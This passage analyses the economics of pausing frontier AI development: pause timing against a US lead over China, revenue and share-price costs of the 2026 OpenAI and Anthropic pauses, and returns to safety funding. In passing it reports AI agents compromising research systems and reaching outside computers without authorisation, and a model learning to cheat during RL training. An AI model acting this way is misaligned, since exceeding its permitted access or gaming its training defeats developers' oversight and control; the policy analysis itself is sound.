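The result changes if the advance also attracts investment. If investors buy chips six months earlier as a result, only 4.1 months are recovered, and later time has to be worth 2.9 times as much as earlier time. If they buy chips a year earlier, no time is recovered. The argument is therefore much stronger for a researcher who improves a method without attracting investment than for a founder whose $10 billion company convinces investors to build more data centres.

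The same accumulation of hardware reduces what an early pause can achieve. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the period by only 5.2 months, because compute has quadrupled by the time development resumes. The upper half of the capability range then takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9. The faster pace reduces exposure, but it also leaves researchers less time with the systems they most need to study. A pause from which they learn nothing lowers the risk only if it begins before month 12.8.

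A regulator could prevent the rush by also limiting research compute after the pause. After a year's wait, a developer could repeat its original schedule with 12.5 per cent of its compute instead of 50 per cent, reaching every stage exactly a year late. Gan's figure of a 15 per cent risk after a year's pause, with the freed chips moved to safety research, assumes such a limit. The figure is 20 per cent if a similar pause is followed by research at the usual share of compute.

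### How long a rival allows

A country can delay only as long as it accepts the risk that a rival will overtake it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the US so closely. An American slowdown would therefore slow Chinese developers too. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads by four to eight months, and that this lead would last about a year if American development stopped. These estimates imply that each month of pause uses up roughly half a month of the lead.

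Parrack (2026) is more optimistic in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* because the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more of the research, compute increasingly substitutes for researchers, so the US could speed up again if it had to. Parrack considers several ways this could fail, including export controls collapsing or China pooling its compute when the US couldn't.

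A country with a limited lead has a reason to wait before slowing down, because if it uses up the lead at the start, it has none left if a later model behaves alarmingly. But the AI Futures Project warns that a government that plans to wait may change its mind. By the time everyone agrees that the Automated Coder milestone has been reached, developers may also have passed more dangerous ones. Slowing down early gives regulators practice and makes later limits easier to introduce. It may even preserve the lead if American companies use the time to improve their security, since China could currently steal the models that a faster race would produce.

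The project's staff agree that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly Automated Coder. Some think starting today would be clearly good, while others think it would be neutral or only weakly good. Gan's results fit a start around Automated Coder, since AI can do less of the safety research before then and waiting becomes dangerous long after it.

The lead may still be too short. In Gan's scenario, a cap on monthly hazard uses 12 months of the lead. The same kind of cap uses 25 months if safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

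### An extra year or two

According to The Indian Express, Amodei believed that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He did not propose a halt. He assumed that researchers can learn a great deal from existing models, which he called "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He also thought time was short, because misaligned agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers within six to 12 months.

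He also assumed that safety research is productive. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause lowers the risk to 40 per cent and a two-year pause lowers it to 18 per cent. If the research is half as productive, the figures are 57 and 41 per cent, so the second year matters a great deal.

That second year would probably outlast the American lead. Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the US and its allies, and he supported chip export restrictions, stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised copying. The New Indian Express objects that he was asking the US to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims conflict less if, as ChinaTalk argues, Chinese progress depends heavily on following American models. Amodei's essay also proposed coordinating with China, and an agreement could make a longer delay possible.

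Amodei published a second essay in November 2026. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead allows. He wanted the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he thought the US should resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

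Lifland read Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the US could make the risk very small without an international agreement. Under Gan's equations, reducing the risk from 75 to 5 per cent takes a pause of almost four years if safety research has its usual compute. Moving the chips freed by the pause into safety research shortens it to about 19 months, if what researchers learn from the first model still works on the last.

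## What a pause costs the developer that makes it

The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 lasted days or weeks, and both companies kept selling access to their existing models. A pause like this costs a developer money in four ways. Revenue from better products arrives later. Research chips lose value while they sit idle, because newer chips keep coming out. Some customers leave for rivals, and investors may pay less for the developer's shares. The developer can recover part of the loss by using its research chips to serve customers.

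### Revenue that arrives a week late

It is tempting to price a week's pause at a week's revenue. But a developer that keeps serving customers still earns money during the pause, and what it loses is a week of growth. Let R(t) be its revenue at time t, in dollars a year, and suppose that a pause of length Δ makes every later level of revenue arrive Δ later. Over a fixed period, the loss is

∫ R(t) dt − ∫ R(t − Δ) dt ≈ Δ × [R(end) − R(start)]

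The two integrals contain the same revenue except at the start and end of the period. The delayed developer stays at its starting revenue for an extra Δ and misses the last Δ at its final revenue. The revenue in between comes later but still falls within the period.

Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. A projection of $100 billion for the end of the year also comes from unnamed sources. With those figures, delaying revenue growth by one week would cost Anthropic 1/52 × ($100 billion − $65 billion), or about $0.7 billion, by the end of the year. If all revenue stopped for a week, Anthropic would lose $1.25 billion at the July run rate.

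Anthropic has since filed to go public, which gives a firmer starting figure. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the third quarter at $16.8 billion, 45 per cent higher. That implies an annual rate of $67 billion in mid-August, which fits the Reuters figure well. At that rate, a week without revenue would cost $1.3 billion.

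The year-end figure is still a guess because the October filing left the run rate blank. If revenue kept growing by 45 per cent a quarter, the run rate would reach $117 billion by the end of December, and a one-week delay starting in mid-August would cost $0.96 billion. If growth fell by half, the run rate would reach $91 billion and the delay would cost $0.46 billion. The original figure of $0.7 billion is about halfway between these two costs.

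These costs also depend on when the measured period ends, because the developer is still a week behind on 1 January. OpenAI has told investors to expect about $105 billion of revenue in 2027, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a commentary on Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was $50 billion. To earn $105 billion over the following year with steady growth, its run rate would have to rise from $50 billion to $160 billion, and a one-week delay would cost $2.1 billion.

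Other assumptions make the formula's answer too high. Revenue also grows because the developer opens data centres, hires salespeople and finds new uses for models it already has, all of which can continue while research is paused. If only half of Anthropic's growth depended on new models, the $0.7 billion would fall to $0.35 billion. A developer can also make up some of the lost time afterwards, as it does in Gan's scenario, because its stock of chips keeps growing during the pause.

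### Chips, customers and investors

A developer that has leased chips pays for them whether it uses them or not. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or nearly $1 billion a week. If half of that went to research and a pause idled all the research chips, OpenAI would pay $0.5 billion a week for chips it wasn't using. Adding this sum to the lost revenue would count the same loss twice, because OpenAI would have paid for the chips anyway and would have used them to produce the better models that bring in the later revenue. The chip bill is useful as a separate estimate of what a week of research is worth, since a developer presumably expects its research to be worth at least what it costs.

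A pause doesn't shrink the chip bill, so lost revenue comes almost entirely out of profit. A one-week delay costing $0.7 billion would equal about 70 per cent of Anthropic's second-quarter operating income of $974 million. Anthropic could still easily pay, as it has $131 billion in cash according to Mowshowitz.

Renting out the idle capacity can recover much of the loss. In Gan's scenario, a developer normally uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research and 45 per cent to serve customers, and the value of its services grows with the square root of the compute used to provide them. Moving the research chips to customer services raises the customer share to 95 per cent of compute and increases the value of the services by 45 per cent. If Anthropic's revenue rose in proportion, the company would earn an extra $0.57 billion in a week, which would cover most of the cost of the delay.

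That is close to the best case, because customers would have to want the extra capacity at short notice and the developer might have to cut prices to sell it. A company short of chips should find buyers more easily than most, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to be short even with about $800 billion of compute commitments. But a developer that sells the capacity gives up much of the safety gain from the pause.

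The evidence on how fast customers leave is mixed. Freedom Bunker describes a Wall Street Journal chart comparing business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic models through OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. OpenAI's share of the two companies' total rose from about 20 per cent in January to nearly 60 per cent in the weeks after it launched GPT-6 in September, then fell to the mid-30s. OpenRouter's users can change models very easily, so they probably switch more than a bank with a yearly contract would. Anthropic's filing reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, meaning that customers from a year earlier, including any who left, were together spending about nine times as much.

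A pause could cost a developer more through its investors than through its customers. In late 2026 Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), which carries the Wall Street Journal's report. If a pause had lowered the price of those shares by 1 per cent, Anthropic would have received $0.8 billion less. The table adds up the costs of a hypothetical one-week pause, using Anthropic's figures and invented changes of 1 per cent.

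| Effect of a one-week pause | Gain or loss, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue grows a week late, counted to the end of the year | −0.67 |
| Research chips stand idle | Already counted in the line above |
| 1 per cent of revenue goes to rivals for six months | −0.33 |
| $81 billion of shares sell for 1 per cent less | −0.81 |
| Freed research chips serve customers | +0.57 |
| Total | −1.24 |

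The share price has the largest effect in the table and is the hardest to predict. Anthropic made its record offering a few months after announcing a pause in some training, so investors weren't frightened away, although nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the pause. OpenAI lowered the valuation in its latest funding round from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, which costs its existing shareholders about $1.1 billion for every $10 billion raised. But the investors' worries in the Journal's report are about OpenAI's finances, not its pauses.

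A pause may also save money by preventing accidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An attack serious enough to bring lawsuits or a government ban could cost the developer far more than a few weeks of lost growth.

### The few months in which a model pays for itself

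The formula assumes that a late model earns as much as an early one. The policy writer Dean Ball argued otherwise in June 2026 (quoted in Willison 2026). In his account, training a frontier model costs an enormous amount, and developers earn back a large part of it in the first few months after release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. If the rivals don't wait, each week of delay shortens that period.

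For example, suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and earns $0.5 billion a week more than its predecessor would have, until rivals match it 16 weeks after its planned release. If the developer releases it on time, it earns an extra $8 billion, for a profit of $3 billion. If the developer holds it back for four weeks, it earns only an extra $6 billion and the profit falls to $1 billion. Revenue is at the same level before the release and after the rivals catch up, so R(end) − R(start) is zero and the formula gives no loss, even though the developer loses $2 billion by waiting.

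If the rivals also wait four weeks, the developer still gets its full 16 weeks, and the $8 billion comes four weeks later. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, that delay costs about $60 million. The developer therefore loses about 30 times as much by pausing alone as by pausing with everyone else. Anthropic's position is consistent with this. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, the company won't slow down alone and wants any wider slowdown to cover the whole industry. Anthropic also claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", which means using AI to improve AI.

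OpenAI's share of spending rose after GPT-6, but most of the gain was gone within three months, which fits Ball's account. But Ball gave no figures for how much of a model's cost the developer recovers in those months, and an older model can keep earning money from customers who see no reason to switch. He was also writing about government limits on who could use new models, which hold back a product the developer has already paid for. A developer that pauses early in training has more time to catch up before release.

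### The pauses of 2026

Most of the 2026 pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service used for training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. On 7 August it also stopped internal work on its new model, Astra, if the work didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

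OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers the pause that followed incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to outside computers. The dates of OpenAI's September pause come from The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

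| Developer | What stopped | What continued | How long | Cost the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Customer products and other research | Two weeks | "Great cost and delays to frontier research" from the summer's security work, with no figure |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and safety tests | Until 28 August | No separate figure |
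| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Customer products, and tests of its own defences | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | None |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of earlier models | No new date announced | None |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Other RL training | Several weeks, with some environments still paused on 31 August | None |

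The only dollar estimate from that summer is for the compute OpenAI used to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, not for the pause. Experts told Fortune that this compute was probably worth $4 million to $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The estimate excludes the engineers' time and the delay to OpenAI's models.

The delay formula gives a rough upper estimate of the losses from the pauses themselves. OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was nearly 20 per cent below its plan for the fourth quarter, so the planned run rate was about $62 billion, up from $50 billion at the end of September. If two weeks of pause had delayed that whole $12 billion rise by two weeks, OpenAI would have lost about $0.5 billion in the quarter. The 11-day pause would have cost just under $0.4 billion. The real losses were probably smaller because much of the research continued,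 unless the pauses also made the next models worse or let a rival release first.

The new safeguards may set OpenAI back more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute used by the AI systems it watches. Suppose those systems use half of a developer's research compute. The same research would then need 10 per cent more compute. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, a year's research would take two and a half weeks longer. After the September pause, OpenAI also decided to train its frontier models without internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead. This may teach the models less about using the live web.

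Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was a different kind of decision, because OpenAI had already paid to develop it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model was more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". GPT-6.2 came out later in the autumn to a mixed response, and the people who spoke to the Journal blamed it for much of the slowdown in sales. If OpenAI had planned to climb steadily to $62 billion by the end of November, staying at $50 billion cost it about $1 billion in two months. By the formula, delaying the planned growth by a week would have cost about $0.2 billion. A developer may therefore lose less by taking a few more weeks than by releasing a model that customers don't want.

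Anthropic also made several less visible sacrifices before the summer. In February it threw away three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to cheat. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10 per cent of them and fixed those before using them again. That spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. If an engineer costs $1 million a year, 150 engineers cost about $38 million for three months.

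Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.56 billion in the second, even though the freeze and most of the security work fell in the second. The freeze and security work may still have reduced later revenue, since features that weren't built in the second quarter couldn't earn money in the third. Growth slowed from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third, but it would probably have slowed anyway after revenue had more than doubled in a single quarter.

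### What customers give up

Customers lose too, because they have less AI to use and wait longer for better models, and society waits longer for the benefits. Gan estimates the loss to customers for much longer delays than those of 2026, using the scenario that begins at Automated Coder. In this estimate, the value of the service is the square root of the compute that serves customers, multiplied by a measure of model quality that rises tenfold over the period. Gan adds up this value over two and five years, discounting later years slightly, and compares the totals with those under full-speed development.

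In the policies that Gan compares, the developer first puts all its compute into safety research, leaving none for customers. It then resumes development at its original pace, which now takes a smaller share of its compute, and divides the rest between safety and customers. Each policy must keep the monthly hazard under a fixed limit and delay no stage of development by more than a year.

If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, the cheapest policy of this kind starts with 7.5 months of safety research. After that, 21 per cent of compute goes to capability research, 40 per cent to safety and 39 per cent to customers. Customers lose 4.1 per cent of the service value over five years. The most protective policy starts with a full year of safety research and then gives safety all the compute that development doesn't need. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and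 lose 13 per cent of the service value over the same five years.

| Policy | Loss over two years | Loss over five years | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | About half | 4.1% | 8% |
| Most protective | All | 13% | 2% |

Full-speed development has a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe in the scenario. The more protective policy costs customers about three times as much because it still achieves the promised results when safety research is only 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. A regulator with better evidence about that productivity could choose a cheaper policy.

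The five-year losses look small because most of the value comes late. At full speed, customers receive 13.65 times as much value over five years as over the first two, so losing half of the first two years' value reduces the five-year total by less than 4 per cent. Gan also assumes that the developer goes back to serving customers at the usual rate as soon as development ends. The comparison leaves out the chance that a catastrophe prevents later services, which makes full-speed development look better than it should.

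A developer might not survive long enough to provide those later services. Anthropic's operating costs in the second quarter were about $10.6 billion. At that rate, a pause without revenue would cost $26 billion over 7.5 months or $106 billion over 30 months, so the $131 billion that Mowshowitz reports would cover either. But Anthropic's compute commitments are about six times its cash, and a developer that has reached Automated Coder would probably have much higher costs. It would need patient investors or government funding.

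## What the same money buys in safety work

In the example, the founder assumed that each billion dollars spent on safety work removes 0.05 percentage points of risk, which is b in the formula for selling time. A better estimate would account for how much the field already spends, because donors usually fund the most promising projects first.

### What the field spends

Philanthropic spending on AI safety roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026. The table gives estimates for the whole field from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

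| Funder | 2025, in millions of dollars | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

The 2026 total is probably too high. Some money is counted twice, because one funder gives it to another. The OpenAI Foundation has not published the list of AI grants that it said it was finalising in June, and Longview's $200 million is a target from a web page it has since taken down. Leaving out the OpenAI Foundation's grants and halving Longview's figure lowers the total to $1.5 billion. Both totals are far below the 1 per cent of GDP a year that Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers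 justified in most of his scenarios.

Figures for developers' own safety work are harder to find. In Gan's scenario, developers put 5 per cent of their compute into safety research. If OpenAI did that with the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026, its safety research would use $2.5 billion of compute a year, more than all the philanthropists give together. Companies' gifts to outside researchers are much smaller. Nvidia has promised British researchers compute that it values at $250 million over five years, and a joint fund that leading developers set up in 2023 with about $10 million now seems to be winding down.

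### What limits each kind of spending

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists researchers and compute as the main uses of the money. Resolution pays far more than universities and other nonprofits, but it can't match the shares that leading developers give their staff. High salaries add to the field's research when they attract people from other work, but if those people already do safety research elsewhere, most of Resolution's gain is another organisation's loss.

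Resolution will spend its compute budget on AI systems that help with theory and on small and medium-sized experiments. It plans no large training runs and could hardly afford them, since the whole grant would cover little more than a day of OpenAI's compute spending. Researchers who don't work for the developers therefore have to study whatever models the developers let them use.

Evaluators have the same problem with access. Coefficient Giving has recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which will roughly triple in size and expand its testing of AI models. It has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Even when donors pay the investigators, they still need OpenAI to open its records to them. Even an excellent test lowers the risk only if a developer or government acts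 on the result.

In security, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between rival developers to look for leaks and ways models could escape from test environments. Developers pay most of the cost of better security, and an outside donor can't force them to.

Policy work is cheap compared with chips, but American law bars private foundations from funding election campaigns and severely restricts their support for lobbying. Funders also need to avoid conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving donates any shares it receives for investing in AI companies to a malaria charity, so it has no financial stake in the policies it supports.

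Some donors are trying to buy delay. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's original donor, wants to support speed limits on AI, off-switches and certification of data centres. Paying developers to wait would be prohibitively expensive. In the earlier example, a one-week pause cost Anthropic about $1.2 billion, so everything philanthropists expect to give in 2026 would compensate one company for about ten days while its rivals carried on. A campaign that won a legal limit on all developers could gain more frontier weeks for much less, but money can't guarantee that a legislature will pass one.

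### Ten billion dollars in a small field and a large one

A common way to represent diminishing returns is to assume that each doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk. This makes the benefit proportional to the logarithm of total spending:

risk removed in a year = D × log₂((F + X) / F)

F is what the field already spends in a year, X is the extra spending that year, and D is the number of percentage points that one doubling removes. Nobody has measured D, so the table uses an invented value of 0.1. It compares two ways of spending an extra $10 billion.

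| Field's yearly spending | Risk removed if the $10 billion is spent in one year | Risk removed if it is spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2 billion | 0.57 points | 2.58 points |
| $1 billion | 0.35 points | 1.00 points |
| $10 billion | 0.10 points | 0.14 points |

Spending $10 billion all at once does nearly six times as much good in the smallest field as in the largest. In a field that already spends $1 billion a year, the first extra billion removes 0.10 points and the other nine together remove only 0.25. Spreading the money over ten years does more good because each year starts again from the field's usual budget. But if safety work stops mattering after three years, the slow schedule removes only 0.30 points in that field, less than the 0.35 from spending everything in the first year.

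The formula also makes the cost of the next small reduction in risk proportional to F, so the next 0.01 points cost ten times as much in a field that spends ten times as much. With D at 0.1, the founder's $2 billion gift would remove 0.11 points in a field that spends $1.85 billion a year, close to the 0.1 in the original example. In a field that spends $10 billion, it would remove less than 0.03.

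A logarithm grows without limit, so at some point the formula must overstate the benefit, because the amount of risk that can be removed is finite. The formula also overstates the benefit of sudden growth, because a field can't absorb 50 times its usual budget in one year without paying people who have little to contribute. The assumption that each doubling achieves about as much as the last is easier to defend for a field that grows steadily.

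### The price of a basis point

*How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (November 2021), a forum post by Linch Zhang, asked how much effective altruists should pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points. The replies covered all existential risks, including pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

| Who gave or suggested the price | Price of a basis point | Points removed per $1 billion |
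|---|---|---|
| Zach Stein-Perlman | $25 million to $50 million | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Linch Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Simon Skade | $154 million | 0.065 |
| Oliver Habryka | $1 billion | 0.01 |
| Khorton | $3.5 billion | 0.003 |
| Ajeya Cotra, in an interview | $20 billion | 0.0005 |

Zhang was comfortable paying about $100 million, and would pay up to $300 million for an urgent project. At $1 billion he leaned against paying for the work itself, though he would still have funded research into it. He had started from a project that grantmakers used to reject and had recently begun to accept, which suggested roughly where their limit was.

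Skade asked how much more dangerous the world would be if the movement lost some of its money, which he assumed totalled $50 billion. He guessed that losing $2 billion would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years from 10 to 10.13 per cent, which implies a cost of about $154 million per basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). He also guessed that losing all $50 billion would raise the chance to 17 per cent, which implies an average cost of about $71 million per basis point. The average is less than half the first figure, as one would expect with diminishing returns.

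Stein-Perlman first thought of paying $50 million for one basis point. He lowered his price after deciding that he would not take $100 million away from existing organisations in exchange for one basis point. Habryka's figure of $1 billion was a very rough guess. He thought current projects were better value than that, but doubted that they could expand much without getting worse.

The two highest figures measure different things. Khorton multiplied 700,000, the number of present-day lives that a basis point represents, by $5,000, the cost of saving a life through global health work. Cotra's figure came from research on responding faster to new diseases. She described it as a conservative minimum for how much good a very large budget could do, and she thought work on AI was better value.

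In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Nuño Sempere explains the difference between what something is worth and what a buyer should pay for it. Good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he would have been foolish to pay that when excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, reducing existential risk by a basis point may be worth billions of dollars, but a sensible donor would still refuse to pay more than the going rate.

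Sempere then estimated lower and upper limits for that rate. For the lower limit, he divided all the money available for reducing existential risk by the total risk. This gave about $5.4 million per basis point, and he thought donors should readily fund anything that cheap. For the upper limit, he imagined a project that employed 10 million to 100 million people for decades and cut the risk of catastrophe from 100 per cent to zero. That project would cost about $3 billion per basis point, and he would reject anything more expensive. His estimate for technical AI safety research ranged from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, mainly because he thought the whole field might have lowered existential risk by anything from 0.01 to 2 per cent.

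He also thought the field might have done more harm than good. People worried about AI risk had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and those companies' success attracted imitators. If a project leads to more capability research than safety research, its b is negative and a larger grant does more harm.

In 2022 Zhang warned that his numbers were off the cuff and that he didn't want large decisions to be based on them. They are also out of date. If the logarithmic formula is right, the growth in spending from 2025 to 2026 alone would more than triple the price of the next basis point, though better research tools could have lowered it.

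### Money that arrives too late

Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance each year that the decisive period ends, after which safety work can no longer change the outcome. A donation that arrives in two years has a 72 per cent chance of being in time. If the recipient then needs a year to hire people and get them working, the chance falls to 61 per cent. A donor who prefers to invest the money first needs a return of about 18 per cent a year to make up for the risk of being late.

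Coefficient Giving uses a similar argument for expanding now. Organisations take time to plan and recruit, so it values money today more than money in two years. It also expects other donors to arrive, and wants organisations to be large enough by then to use the new donations.

A model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 works out a complete spending schedule for a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and the rest earns interest. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns. Research can go out of date, and influence gets more expensive as other groups compete for it. The funder chooses the schedule that maximises

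chance of success = ∫ p(t) × q(t) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then, given the research and influence built up by that time. The full model also allows for other disasters that could come first.

If AGI was most likely to arrive around 2030 and the safety problem was hard, the model's best schedule was to spend about 35 per cent of the funder's capital each year until 2030. If AGI was most likely to arrive around 2050 and the problem was equally hard, the best schedule was to spend about 6.5 per cent a year. The model's creators thought the field was spending 3 per cent at most. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best schedule did 39 per cent better than steadily spending 2 per cent on research and 2 per cent on influence if AGI was expected around 2030, and 12 per cent better if it was expected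 around 2050.

Philip Trammell, the economist who studied the limits of parallel research, thought this approach was broadly right for someone who controls the entire budget. A donor who controls only part of it has to consider how others will respond, because if one donor spends early, another may decide to save. Trammell had modeled this as a simple game between donors and reached different conclusions.

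He also found mistakes that he thought made the model's numbers unreliable. One involved money spent after a "fire alarm", a late warning that AGI is about to arrive. The model raised this spending to a power, and a lower power was supposed to mean weaker returns. But lowering the power makes the result larger when the spending figure is below one. Half a million dollars is 0.5 in millions but 500,000 in dollars, so the answer depended on the unit. One of the creators accepted the point but replied that the main results assumed no spending after the alarm. He also thought that AI safety donors shared a goal closely enough to treat them as one funder.

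### The Anthropic fortune

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's November 2026 share offering, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that, with a scheme that matches employees' donations, Anthropic expects about a fifth of its shares to go to public benefit.

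Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety, or when. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* reports that the offering documents describe the founders' promises as voluntary and revocable, and that the founders have not settled the dates or the recipients. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some may prefer to give to global health or animal welfare. The Public Benefit Fund will be a company that Anthropic owns, so unlike a foundation, it won't have to pay out a minimum each year. It may also give money to people whose jobs AI affects.

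Suppose the founders give a tenth of their $112 billion to AI safety in equal parts over ten years. That adds $1.1 billion a year to a field spending $1.85 billion. With D at 0.1, the gifts remove 0.68 points over the decade but only 0.20 in the first three years. Giving the same sum within three years removes 0.48 points. The founders should therefore give over three years if they expect the decisive period to end by then, and over ten if they are confident of having that long.

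Donors holding Anthropic shares have so far gained by waiting to give. The company's valuation rose from $380 billion in April to $1.5 trillion in November, so shares donated and sold in the spring would have raised about a quarter as much as the same shares in November. But each extra dollar is less useful when many of the field's donors become rich at once. AI shares are also likely to rise fastest when AI is advancing fastest, which is when the least time remains to spend the proceeds.

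A large endowment can be slow to turn into grants, as the OpenAI Foundation shows. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in late 2025. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, about 0.2 per cent of that amount. The foundation's AI team has three publicly named members.

### People to spend it and machines to do the work

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work and that there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. A recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. That estimate may be high, since recruiters have a reason to make the job sound important, but even at that rate, giving away $10 billion in a year would take about 330 grantmakers, and Coefficient Giving has 43 people on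 its AI teams.

Smaller funders still run out of money before they run out of projects. In 2026, reviewers for a new programme, grantmaking.ai, endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but its $1 million paid for only 33. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main round and recommended $63 million. Larger organisations can grow too. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, is using part of the over $30 million it raised to expand its technical team (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). These examples show that the field can use tens of millions of dollars more, which is far less than $10 billion.

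Resolution has a more ambitious plan for large sums. It argues that AI systems can now make real progress on alignment theory, so a nonprofit can turn money into research without hiring someone for each new piece of work. But $52 million of its own $160 million grant still depends on how well it hires and how much compute it needs.

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study each used about $4 of AI model time an hour. At that price, $1 billion would run about 28,500 of them around the clock for a year, not counting the chips for their experiments. The same sum would employ about 3,300 people for a year at $300,000 each. But people would still have to judge any results that no test can score. If one researcher could check the work of 50 agents, the field would need 570 such researchers, and finding them would probably take longer than buying the computing time.

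## Putting risk and delay on one scale

Donors' prices show what it costs to reduce risk, but not what the reduction is worth. To judge a week of delay, people also need to know how much risk the week must remove to make up for what is lost by waiting. That amount depends on how they value lives, wealth and the future.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Economists estimate it from what people pay for safety features in cars, or the extra pay they want for dangerous jobs. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That total is called the value of a statistical life, and American agencies generally use about $10 million.

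At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. The $10 billion in Joshc's question is about three-millionths of this, so it is equivalent to 0.0003 percentage points of national extinction risk. Avoiding a basis point of that risk is worth $340 billion, and avoiding a full percentage point is worth $34 trillion, more than the American economy produces in a year.

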